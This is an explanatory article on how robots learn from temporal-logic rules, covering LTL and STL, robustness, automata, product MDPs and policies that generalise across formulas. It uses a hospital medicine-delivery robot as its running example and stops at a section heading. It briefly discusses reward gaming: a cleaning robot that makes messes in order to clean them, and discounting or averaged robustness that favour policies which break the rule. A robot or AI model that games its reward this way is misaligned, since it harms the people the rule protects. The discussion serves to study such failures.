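# Learning robot behaviour from temporal-logic rules, and whether readable rules justify trust

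## What is a temporal-logic task rule, and what is apprenticeship learning?

A temporal-logic task rule is a formula that specifies which conditions must hold while a robot works, and whether they must hold always, eventually, at the next step, or until something else happens. Temporal logics come from research on checking hardware and software designs, and roboticists now use them to specify tasks. Apprenticeship learning means learning how to act from demonstrations instead of from a hand-written objective. The two are combined when a robot has to learn behaviour that satisfies a given rule, or has to work out the rule by watching someone who already follows it.

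A hospital robot that carries medicine to a ward must not enter the ward until it has disinfected itself at a dispenser, and it must eventually deliver the medicine there. A person understands both requirements immediately, but they need to be stated formally for a machine to learn from them.

### States, policies and demonstrations

Researchers usually model such a robot as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions the robot can take in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

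Three states are enough for a toy version of the hospital: corridor, dispenser and ward. The robot starts in the corridor, where it can head for the dispenser or for the ward. From the dispenser it can only go back to the corridor. Once in the ward it hands over the medicine and stays. The floor slopes a little, so 2 times in 100 a robot that sets out for the dispenser rolls through the ward door instead. (The numbers are illustrative.)

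A trajectory is a record of the states the robot passed through and the actions it took. A policy is the robot's way of choosing its next action. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines policies so that they can depend on the whole trajectory so far, and calls a policy *stationary* if it depends only on the current state.

Rules describe states through atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "the robot is in the ward". A labelling function maps each state to the propositions true in it. In the toy hospital, *disinfect* is true at the dispenser, *ward* and *deliver* are both true in the ward, and none of the three is true in the corridor. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes how a robot's continuous path through a building turns into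 a sequence of such labels, with a new entry each time the label changes. Two paths with the same sequence of labels count as the same behaviour, even if the routes differ.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and the learner searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

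In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the most common form of apprenticeship learning, the learner sees trajectories and infers a reward function that would explain them, typically one that distinguishes them as sharply as possible from random behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that IRL often yields a whole class of reward functions rather than a single one. Kasenberg and Scheutz report the complaints that people may find the inferred rewards hard to explain and that rewards cannot represent complicated goals that unfold over time. The second complaint is the usual reason for turning to temporal logic, but it is true only with a qualification that requires explaining the logic first.

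### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of steps, at each of which every proposition is either true or false. Its formulas combine propositions using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and four operators about time.

| Formula | Reading | Holds at a step when | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬stairs: never go onto the stairs |
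| F p | eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | F deliver: deliver at some point |
| X p | next p | p holds at the following step | X corridor: be in the corridor one step from now |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬ward U disinfect: stay out of the ward until disinfecting |

The operators can be nested, and Tumova and colleagues give some examples. GF p means that p must recur forever, as in a patrol. FG p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true. (¬r U q) ∧ (¬q U p) sets a fixed order, with p first, then q, and only then r. G(p → F q) means that a response q must always follow a request p.

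The hospital task then reads

(¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver

LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, so we need a convention for runs that end. The simplest is to treat the last state as repeating forever. Under this convention, four short runs give the following results.

| Run | ¬ward U disinfect | F deliver | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, dispenser, corridor, ward | true | true | satisfied |
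| corridor, ward | false | true | broken |
| corridor, dispenser, corridor | true | false | broken |
| corridor | false | false | broken |

The last row surprises many people. A robot that waits in the corridor for ever never enters the ward, but it still breaks the first half of the rule, because *until* also requires its second part to happen. In everyday English, "don't go in until you've washed your hands" doesn't require someone who stays outside to wash. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate LTL formulas into English. Half of one class of 57 students read *until* in the everyday way at least once, as did 9 of 11 students in a later group. So did 2 of the 29 researchers, all of whom already had some exposure to LTL.

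Logicians use a separate operator, *weak until* (W), for the everyday reading. It also holds if the second part never happens and the first part holds for ever. In the full hospital rule, the two operators have the same effect. The robot can deliver only in the ward, so F deliver requires it to enter, and under either operator it must disinfect first. Without the delivery clause, say on a day with no medicine to carry, the strong version would still require the robot to go to the dispenser, even if it never entered the ward.

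In p U q, p must hold at every step before q becomes true, but it need not hold at the step when q does. A robot could therefore satisfy ¬ward U disinfect by using a dispenser just inside the ward door, if it enters and disinfects in the same step. The infection-control team probably wanted it to disinfect before entering.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

LTL has no clock. F deliver is true of a robot that delivers next month. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Tumova and colleagues credit to Maler and Nickovic in 2004, works on measured quantities that vary over time. It replaces atomic propositions with thresholds and lets each temporal operator carry an interval. If d is the robot's distance from the ward door in metres and s the seconds of spray it has received, then

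(d ≥ 1) U[0,300] (s ≥ 20)

means that within 300 seconds the robot has received 20 seconds of spray, and that it stays at least a metre from the door up to that moment. Likewise F[0,900] sets a deadline of fifteen minutes, and G[0,4] covers every moment of the next four seconds.

Measured quantities also make it possible to calculate by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a rule. This number is called robustness, and Donzé and Maler introduced it for STL in 2010. For a single threshold, robustness is the margin. Under "d ≥ 0.5", for example, a distance of 0.6 has robustness 0.1. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

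Suppose that the robot approaches a patient to hand over medicine. It must never come closer than half a metre, and at some moment it must be within 0.8 metres so that the patient can reach the tray:

G[0,4](d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,4](d ≤ 0.8)

where d is now the distance to the patient. A sensor takes one reading a second.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
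| Margin for d ≥ 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Margin for d ≤ 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The robustness of the "always" part is the lowest number in its row, 0.1, and that of the "eventually" part is the highest in its row, 0.2. The robustness of the whole rule is the smaller of the two, 0.1, which means the robot complied with a margin of ten centimetres.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive robustness value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the rule, and a negative value guarantees that it violates the rule. A value of zero doesn't determine which is the case. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) points out for robot arms that the closer the value is to zero, the smaller the change in the signal needed to reverse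 the result. In this example, if the robot had come 15 centimetres closer at second 2, the distance would have been 0.45 metres and the robustness −0.05.

The number is also crude because it depends on a single reading. A robot that hovered 0.6 metres from the patient for all five seconds would get the same score of 0.1. Where a rule combines metres with seconds of spray, as in the door example, taking the minimum means comparing different units, so someone has to choose how to scale them.

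### What a reward can express depends on the state

We can use the toy hospital, without the slope, to examine the complaint that rewards cannot represent goals that unfold over time. Suppose the robot's state is only its location. A robot in the corridor can do three things: go straight to the ward, which breaks the rule; disinfect, come back and deliver, which is right; or go back and forth between the corridor and the dispenser forever.

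Suppose reaching the ward earns 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the designer adds a bonus for each visit to the dispenser to encourage disinfecting. With a bonus of 1, going straight in is worth 10, while the right course, visiting the dispenser once and then entering the ward, is worth 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, so the learner goes straight in. With a bonus of 3, the right course is worth 11.1, but returning to the dispenser forever is worth about 15.8, so the learner never delivers. At a bonus of exactly 1.9, all three courses are worth 10, and the learner has no reason to pick the right one.

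Choosing other numbers won't help, because the value of the right course always equals 0.19 times the value of shuttling plus 0.81 times the value of going straight in, and an average cannot exceed both of the values it averages. Disinfecting twice or ten times before delivering only changes the weights.

The robot should turn towards the dispenser on its first visit to the corridor and towards the ward on its second, but the state doesn't record which visit it is. A policy based only on location therefore has to treat the two visits alike.

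Suppose the state also records whether the robot has disinfected, and the robot earns 10 for arriving in the ward disinfected and nothing for anything else. The right course is then worth 8.1 and the other two are worth zero. The reward is still an ordinary one that depends only on the current step. If the dispenser stood in a lobby that was the only way into the ward, location alone would have been enough.

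Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, gave the argument its best-known form in robot ethics. Their example is an MDP with three states and two norms. After a state where p holds, the agent must bring about q and then r; after a state where s holds, it must bring about q and then *not* r. The middle state, where q holds, looks the same in both cases, but the correct action there alternates from one visit to the next. For any reward on states and actions, at least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state, and such a policy chooses wrongly at half of the visits in the correct sequence. They conclude that IRL cannot learn such norms "unless each state contains sufficient information" about the agent's history. The argument depends heavily on that condition, which the short version in Kasenberg and Scheutz omits.

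Abel and colleagues later proved a more general result: for each of three ways of defining a task, there are environments where no reward on the current state and action captures some tasks. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the robot's coordinates. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides, for any finite environment, whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. Their theorem assumes a fixed description of the state, so it doesn't address what happens when the designer changes that description.

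Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already described that remedy in 1996, in *Rewarding Behaviors*. Their example was a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody had recently asked for it. They observed that adding variables for the relevant history turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, but that choosing the variables by hand takes considerable cleverness. Their method derives the extra memory automatically from a temporal-logic formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes the same remedy, using a variable for whether the user's hands are clean, and says it works in all but pathological cases.

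Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put the memory into a small finite-state machine that runs beside the robot and changes state when something relevant happens, such as picking up the coffee. The reward may depend on the environment's history, but once the machine's state is included, it depends only on the present. Because the machine is finite, it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the robot has visited a place.

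Arnold and colleagues anticipated the objection that one can always add memory to the state, and gave two answers. First, a state that stored enough to obey every conceivable norm would have to store the agent's entire history, so no state would ever recur and the learner could not generalise. Second, storing only what matters avoids this problem, but something other than IRL has to decide what matters. The first answer is weak against a designer with one particular rule in mind, since the hospital rule needs only a single yes-or-no fact. The second is stronger, because if a learner records only locations and the demonstrator leaves the corridor sometimes by one exit and sometimes by the other, IRL itself provides no way to identify which unrecorded fact explains the difference. The case for temporal logic is therefore narrower than the claim that rewards cannot express temporal goals. A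 temporal-logic rule determines what the robot has to remember, whereas a reward function can be defined over a state that leaves it out.

### From rule to behaviour, and from behaviour to rule

Two learning problems follow, and it is easy to run them together because both involve a robot, a formula and some trajectories.

In the first problem, the robot is given the rule and has to find behaviour that follows it. The usual aim is a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. In the toy hospital, that probability is 0.98, because the robot has to set out for the dispenser once, and 2 times in 100 the sloping floor makes it roll into the ward undisinfected. No later action can undo the breach. More training cannot raise the probability, but levelling the floor would. Methods for this problem generally translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that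 tracks progress on the rule and so provides the missing memory.

In the second, somebody demonstrates the behaviour and the learner looks for a formula that explains it. The run "corridor, dispenser, corridor, ward" satisfies the hospital rule. It also satisfies F disinfect, which allows disinfecting after the delivery, and X disinfect, which requires going to the dispenser at the next step. The learner cannot tell from this one demonstration which of the three rules the demonstrator was following.

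Kasenberg and Scheutz describe inferring rules and planning with them as complementary problems, just as IRL complements ordinary reinforcement learning. A rule inferred from one set of trajectories can guide planning in a new building, and trajectories from a planner can test a method of inference. Tumova and colleagues list other sources of rules: an engineer can write the formula directly, draw it in a graphical interface, have software translate it from structured English, or, more recently, have a large language model translate it from free text.

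### Verification, validation and trust

Wherever the formula came from, the robot may fail to satisfy it, or the formula may not capture what people want. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) separates the checks for these two problems, following the software-engineering standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Verification checks that a system satisfies its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the intended use and the needs of the people concerned. Computers can do much of the verification, by simulation or mathematical proof, but validation needs a person who understands both the formula and its purpose.

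The hospital rule would pass verification and ought to fail validation. Outside the toy world, a real robot goes in and out of the ward all day, and (¬ward U disinfect) concerns only the time before the *first* disinfection. A robot that cleans itself on Monday morning may come and go for the rest of the week without breaking the rule. One repair is to add

G(leave → (¬ward W disinfect))

where *leave* is true at the first step outside the ward. This version starts the requirement afresh after each visit. It uses the weak until because the strong one would send the robot back to the dispenser after its very last delivery, for no purpose.

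The labelling function needs validating too. If *disinfect* becomes true whenever the robot stands at the dispenser, the robot can satisfy the formula at an empty dispenser, and a proof that it does so will not reveal the problem. Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool applies whatever property the user wrote, whether or not the user meant it. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. This is an expert's judgement, and they give no count of accidents to support it, but it explains why they treat validation as the neglected half of the work.

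We also need to distinguish trust from calibrated trust. A nurse trusts the robot when she is willing to let it through the ward door unsupervised. Her trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the robot's reliability. If a worn wheel lowers the chance of a clean entry from 98% to 80%, calibrated trust falls too, and she starts to watch the door. A readable rule could help her calibrate her trust if she reads it correctly and it bears on what the robot will do. It could also reassure her without helping her judge the robot's reliability. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly at their tasks even when they reported more understanding and trust.

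## How does a robot learn to satisfy a rule it has been given?

A robot chooses one action at a time, but the hospital rule, (¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver, is true or false of a whole run. The robot therefore needs a running record of its progress on the rule, which an automaton keeps. The robot can then plan if it knows how its actions will turn out, but otherwise it has to learn by trial.

### The rule as an automaton

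The automaton for the hospital rule has four states. Each time the robot moves, the automaton reads the propositions that are true in the new location and changes state as follows.

| Automaton state | Reads *disinfect* | Reads *ward* and *deliver* | Reads neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | disinfected | violated | start |
| disinfected | disinfected | delivered | disinfected |
| delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered |
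| violated | violated | violated | violated |

*Delivered* is the accepting state, so a run that reaches it satisfies the rule. No transition leads out of *delivered* or *violated*. A robot that waits in the corridor for ever stays in *start*.

Four states are enough only because the ward is the one place where the robot can deliver the medicine. If a nurse could take the medicine at the door, *deliver* could become true before *disinfect* without breaking the rule, and the automaton would need a fifth state for "delivered but not yet disinfected".

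A finite run can show that the robot has satisfied this rule. Formulas with this property make up a fragment of LTL called co-safe LTL, and Tumova and colleagues note that an ordinary finite automaton can decide all of them. For a robot that goes in and out of the ward all day, no finite run can show that it has satisfied the repaired rule, because it could still break the rule later. Such rules need a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula can be translated into a Büchi automaton.

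Many Büchi automata are nondeterministic, meaning that the same reading allows several next states, and the automaton accepts if any sequence of choices meets the acceptance condition. For FG charger ("eventually stay on the charger for good"), acceptance depends on correctly guessing the moment after which the robot never leaves. If each action has only one possible result, a planner can make the guess come true because it fixes the whole future in advance. In an MDP, a later slip can make the guess wrong. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use deterministic Rabin automata, which are often much larger. A Rabin automaton accepts a run that visits one specified set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often. In *DeepLTL* (2024), Jackermeier and Abate use a Büchi automaton in which only special jumps require a guess, and the robot decides when to jump. For FG charger, the robot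 would jump once it was on the charger and expected to stay, and leaving afterwards would count as failure.

### The product of robot and rule

Suppose the hospital floor is a grid of 25 cells, with columns a to e and rows 1 to 5. The robot starts in a1, the dispenser is in c3 and the ward is in e1. Combining the robot's MDP with the automaton gives a product MDP, in which each state pairs a cell with an automaton state. There are 25 × 4 = 100 pairs, but three never occur, because the automaton always leaves *start* when the robot reaches the dispenser, and always leaves *start* or *disinfected* when the robot reaches the ward.

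If P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from cell s to cell s′, L is the labelling function and δ is the automaton's transition table, then the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability

P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot's motion is exactly as before, and the automaton follows along. Here are two trajectories through the product.

| Move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
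|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful: cell | a1 | b1 | c1 | c2 | c3 | c2 | c1 | d1 | e1 |
| Automaton | start | start | start | start | disinfected | disinfected | disinfected | disinfected | delivered |
| Failed: cell | a1 | b1 | c1 | d1 | e1 | d1 | c1 | c2 | c3 |
| Automaton | start | start | start | start | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The successful robot passes through c1 twice, going up towards the dispenser at move 2 and right towards the ward at move 6. A policy on the product can assign a different move to each visit, because (c1, start) and (c1, disinfected) are different states. The failed robot reaches the dispenser at move 8, too late to change anything.

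A learner stores the current automaton state and updates it after each move. Jackermeier and Abate point out that it therefore never has to build the product explicitly.

### Planning when the model is known

If every action has only one possible result, the product is a graph, and planning means finding a path through it that ends in a cycle containing an accepting state. Tumova and colleagues call this path and cycle a lasso. For the hospital rule, the path is the successful trajectory in the table and the cycle is staying in the ward. If the search finds no lasso, no strategy satisfies the rule, which trial and error cannot prove.

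When actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with a choice of permitted actions in each, where the robot can stay for ever and keep revisiting every state. It is accepting if staying there meets the automaton's acceptance condition. The 25 states labelled *delivered* form an accepting end component, and the 25 labelled *violated* form a non-accepting one. A disinfected robot that circles the corridors for ever without entering the ward is also in a non-accepting end component.

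Once the robot is inside an accepting end component, it can stay there and satisfy the rule with probability 1. Conversely, whatever policy the robot follows in a finite MDP, the states it visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, so a run that satisfies the rule has to settle in an accepting one. The highest probability of satisfying the rule therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

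Let V(s, q) be that highest probability from product state (s, q). It equals 1 inside an accepting end component, and elsewhere

V(s, q) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′, δ(q, L(s′))),

where the sum runs over the possible next cells s′. Setting V to 1 everywhere outside *violated* would also solve this equation, because a robot can circle for ever among states with value 1. The correct values are the smallest ones that solve it, and linear programming finds them.

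Suppose there is a second dispenser in d1, beside the ward door, where the floor slopes, and 1 in 10 robots that enter d1 roll into the ward before disinfecting. A robot sent to this dispenser satisfies the rule with probability 0.9. A robot that uses the c3 dispenser and reaches the ward through e3 and e2 satisfies it with probability 1, so the planner chooses that route. If the c3 dispenser were out of order, the planner would choose d1 and return a probability of 0.9. "Optimal" here means the highest probability available, even if that probability is low.

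### Learning when the model is unknown

A robot that doesn't know P has to try actions and see what happens. The simplest reward is 1 for reaching *delivered* and 0 for everything else. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe how Q-learning, a standard method, works on the product. The robot keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in cell s with the automaton in state u. After each move it shifts the estimate part of the way towards

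r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′),

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

This works, but slowly, because the robot has to complete the whole sequence of dispenser and ward by chance before it receives any reward. The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues provide both the memory and the reward at each step, and they help because the learner can inspect them. In the main example, an office robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it without stepping on decorations. The machine gives a reward of 1 on delivery and ends the episode without reward if the robot steps on one.

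Because the machine's table is known, the robot can learn from one real move as if it had made that move in every possible state of the machine. Suppose the hospital robot moves from d1 into the ward in the original, one-dispenser grid, and this takes the machine from *start* to *violated*. The table shows that the same move would have taken the machine from *disinfected* to *delivered*, so the robot can update its estimate for that case too, even though the actual run broke the rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these extra lessons counterfactual experiences.

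Another approach splits the problem into pieces, with one small policy for each transition in the machine and a higher-level policy to choose among them. This often learns quickly but can settle on a worse solution, because each small policy reaches its own goal as fast as possible regardless of what comes next. The coffee robot learns to use the nearest coffee station even when a farther one would make the total trip shorter. A hospital robot trained this way would learn to head for the nearest dispenser even if there were a slope on the way.

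A designer could also reward the robot whenever the automaton moves forward. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, does this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each product state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Say Φ is 0.5 in *disinfected* and 0 in the other three automaton states, with γ = 0.9. The robot then receives 0.45 when it disinfects, loses 0.05 on each later move that doesn't deliver, and loses 0.5 on delivery. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero whether the robot delivers or wanders for ever after disinfecting, so the early reward signals progress without giving the robot a reason to stop there.

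### Rewards that favour breaking the rule

Other rewards do change which policy is best. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, repeat the familiar example of an office robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans up and learns to make messes first. The flaw in that reward is obvious. A reward of 1 for satisfying the rule, with ordinary discounting, looks much safer but can also favour the wrong policy.

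In the grid with two dispensers, the route through d1 takes four moves, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its reward counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. The robot receives this reward 9 times in 10. The safe route takes eight moves.

| | Chance of satisfying the rule | Moves | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispenser in d1 | 90% | 4 | 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.66 |
| Dispenser in c3 | 100% | 8 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |

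The learner chooses d1 and breaks the rule once in ten runs, even though it is rewarded only for satisfying the rule. A penalty of 1 for entering the ward undisinfected lowers the value of the risky route only to 0.58. The penalty would have to be a little over 2 to change the choice. Raising the discount factor above about 0.97 would also change the choice, but a longer detour would require an even higher factor.

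Voloshin and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023, called eventual discounting. It discounts successive visits to accepting states but not the moves between them, so a slow success counts as much as a quick one. Jackermeier and Abate derive a bound on what can still go wrong. The best achievable satisfaction probability exceeds that of the reward-maximising policy by at most

2 log(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that *fail* the rule. For the hospital rule O is zero, since a run that reaches *delivered* cannot fail, and so the policy with the highest reward also has the highest chance of satisfying the rule. A patrol robot is harder to reward correctly, because it may complete many rounds before it breaks down and collect a reward for each. If failed runs contain up to ten accepting visits on average and γ is 0.99, the bound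 allows a loss of 20 percentage points.

Despite showing this, Jackermeier and Abate choose ordinary discounting, because eventual discounting doesn't reward a robot for finishing sooner. They argue that in practice people often prefer a faster policy even if it satisfies the formula slightly less often. That is reasonable for a robot fetching coffee, but for infection control, the hospital should decide how many breaches to accept in exchange for faster delivery. A discount factor hidden in the training code sets that tradeoff without anyone having discussed it.

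### Robustness as the reward

Rewards based on an automaton depend on true-or-false facts, but many robot tasks involve distances and angles. Li and colleagues instead used robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a rule, as the reward. STL can express rules about measured quantities, but they thought its compulsory time limits were unsuitable for learning. A designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge may not know how long opening the door should take, and a limit too tight for the motors makes the task impossible. Li and colleagues therefore defined a variant, truncated linear temporal logic, which has thresholds like STL but makes time limits optional and applies to finite runs of any length.

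In one simulated task, an arm with three joints had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

FG(distance to goal < 0.2) ∧ G(outside both obstacles).

The robustness reward follows automatically from the formula by taking minima and maxima, as in the example of the robot approaching a patient. It depends on the whole trajectory, so the robot receives it only at the end of each attempt. Li and colleagues compared it with two hand-written rewards, one that added 5 near the goal and subtracted 2 for touching an obstacle, and one based on distances. The arm learned faster with the robustness reward and ended up with policies that had higher robustness, but only that reward was designed to maximise robustness. Li and colleagues also trained a real Baxter robot to place a piece of toast.

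The minima and maxima make gradient-based learning difficult because they have kinks, where the gradient is undefined. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) replaces them with smooth approximations. The paper includes a proof that the smoothed reward keeps similar guarantees, and it reports much faster learning.

Those guarantees apply to one trajectory at a time. If its robustness is above zero, it satisfies the rule. A learner maximises the *average* robustness over many trajectories, which can be high even when violations are frequent. Under the earlier rule for approaching a patient, with its limits of 0.5 and 0.8 metres, a slow approach that always stops at 0.52 metres has a robustness of 0.02. A fast approach stops at 0.65 metres in nine runs out of ten, with a robustness of 0.15, and skids to 0.45 metres in the tenth, with a robustness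 of −0.05. Its average is higher, at 0.13, so the learner selects it despite the violations. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *PlatoLTL*, give this bias as a reason not to use robustness as the objective. They use it instead as a potential for shaping, where it can guide the search without changing which policy is best.

### One policy for many rules

All the methods described so far train the robot for one rule, so if the hospital changes the rule, the robot has to be trained again. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained single policies that take the formula as an input and are meant to follow formulas that were not used in training.

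LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues published in 2021, feeds the formula's structure into a neural network and rewrites the formula as the robot acts. For example, (¬ward U disinfect) ∧ F deliver tells the robot to stay out of the ward until it has disinfected, and to eventually make a delivery. Once the robot has disinfected, the formula shrinks to F deliver. The policy has to learn what *until* and *eventually* mean during training. The method cannot train on rules such as an endless patrol, because the rewriting never marks the rule as satisfied and so the robot never receives a positive reward.

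Jackermeier and Abate rely more on the automaton. They train their policy on random lists of subgoals, without any formulas. Each subgoal consists of something to reach and something to avoid, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for touching something it should have avoided. The lists start short and get harder. When the robot receives a new formula, the program builds the automaton, searches it for every route to an accepting cycle and turns each route into such a list. For the hospital rule, the list is "reach *disinfect* while avoiding *ward*, then reach *deliver*". If there are several lists, the robot follows the one it estimates, from its training, that it is most likely to complete. For example, if it must reach green or yellow without ever touching blue, it can head for yellow when blue areas make green risky.

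They tested DeepLTL on 16 complicated formulas in three simulated settings: a 7 × 7 grid of letters, a robot driving among coloured zones, and a flat world of overlapping regions. One formula for the letter grid was

((a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) → F(e ∧ F(f ∧ F g))) U (h ∧ F i).

DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the formula, and LTL2Action in 7% to 100%. DeepLTL was also usually faster. On the first letter-grid formula, it needed about 10 steps on average, while LTL2Action needed 29.

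Two newer methods have exposed weaknesses in DeepLTL and in each other. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current subgoal, and tests it on longer formulas with more things to avoid. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, which keeps the whole list of subgoals but describes each one by a short logical formula, whereas DeepLTL lists every combination of propositions that would satisfy it. With four propositions, "a and not c" covers four combinations, and the lists grow quickly when many facts can be true at once. StructLTL builds its representation of "a and b" from what it has learned about a and b separately.

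Jackermeier and colleagues compared the methods in two simulated settings. In one, all green zones disappear as soon as the robot enters a purple one, so a robot that needs to reach a green zone later has to plan ahead. In the other, the robot carries crates and vases between regions of a warehouse. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the formulas in each group.

| Test | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
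|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, 8 formulas | 18–91% | 78–96% | 49–100% | 92–99% |
| Warehouse, 10 formulas | 6–98% | 52–99% | 6–99%* | 80–99% |
| Warehouse, 6 formulas with unseen combinations | not tested | 4–78% | 45–77%* | 77–97% |

\* A simplified version, because GenZ-LTL's hand-designed way of reducing the robot's observations doesn't work in the warehouse.

GenZ-LTL did as well as StructLTL on most of the zone formulas and usually finished sooner, but it scored only 49% to 65% on the three that required looking ahead, as one would expect of a policy that is given one subgoal at a time. In the warehouse, it scored 6% on the instruction to pick up a crate and carry it to region B without putting it down on the way.

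The last row is the hardest test of generalisation. In training, the robots had met subgoals that combined at most two propositions, and the test formulas combined three. DeepLTL scored 4%, 11% and 12% on three of the six formulas, so a policy that does well on some new formulas can still fail on those that combine propositions in new ways. StructLTL scored above 88% on five of the six and averaged 77% on the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 93%. Both DeepLTL and the simplified GenZ-LTL beat StructLTL on one of the ordinary warehouse formulas.

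The inventors of the winning method made these comparisons, tuning and running the older methods themselves. The success rate also counts running out of time and entering a forbidden zone as the same failure, though the difference would matter a great deal in a hospital. Jackermeier and colleagues plot violations separately and find that robots trained with StructLTL generally commit fewer than those trained with the other methods.

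Cloete and colleagues tested the approach on more realistic simulated robots: a four-legged robot, a pair of drones and a mechanical arm that moves coloured cubes to given places. They extended StructLTL so that propositions could include numbers, such as the exact position where a cube should go. The arm almost never succeeded through unguided trial and error, because it received no reward until it had grasped the right cube, carried it to the right place and turned it to the right angle. Potential-based shaping raised its success rates from near zero to between 75.7% and 97.1%.

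If the shaping potential takes the smaller of two margins, as robustness does for "and", then for "hold the cube and be at the target" it draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target, where it achieves neither. Cloete and colleagues had the designer mark which facts tend to persist once they are true. Holding a cube persists while the arm moves, but being at the target does not persist while the arm goes to fetch a cube, so the potential leads the arm to grasp first.

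### What a correctness guarantee assumes

A planner's guarantee is a theorem about the product MDP, and it holds in the real building only if the model is accurate. If the model leaves out the slope beside the ward door, the planner will treat the dispenser in d1 as safe and may report a satisfaction probability of 1 for a route that fails one time in ten. Tumova and colleagues note that many synthesis methods rely on perfect models, which do not exist in practice.

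Learning from experience removes the need to know P in advance, but all the learning methods above still assume a labelling function that correctly reports which propositions are true. A single wrong label can have a lasting effect because it can change the automaton's state. Suppose a faulty sensor reports *disinfect* once in every 1,000 readings when the robot is nowhere near a dispenser. A robot that waits in the corridor for 50 minutes, with a reading every three seconds, has a 63% chance of at least one false report. One such report moves the automaton to *disinfected* permanently, and the robot then drives into the ward without having disinfected, while its own record shows no violation. Cloete and colleagues leave uncertain and learned labels to future work and describe them as a step towards using such robots in the real world.

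The remaining assumption is that training converges. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with counterfactual experiences converges to an optimal policy if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. That policy is optimal for the reward, so the discounting problem can still arise. The theorem also covers only the policy at the end of training, not breaches along the way. A robot that explores at random will enter the ward undisinfected many times, which is one reason to train in simulation.

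Even this guarantee holds only when the learner stores a separate estimate for every state and action. It does not cover the policies that follow many formulas, because they use neural networks. Their success rates are measured on particular formulas and can vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. In the tests by Jackermeier and Abate, an older method called GCRL-LTL averaged 82% on one flat-world formula over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. With a spread that wide, most of the runs probably learned the task almost perfectly and one hardly learned it at all.

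## What does a rule add when the robot also has demonstrations?

Demonstrations can spare a robot much of the trial and error needed to find its first reward, but people demonstrate imperfectly. They take detours, stop short or brush against things, and a recording doesn't show which of these they intended. A rule gives the learner a way to tell good demonstrations from bad ones.

### Scoring and ranking demonstrations

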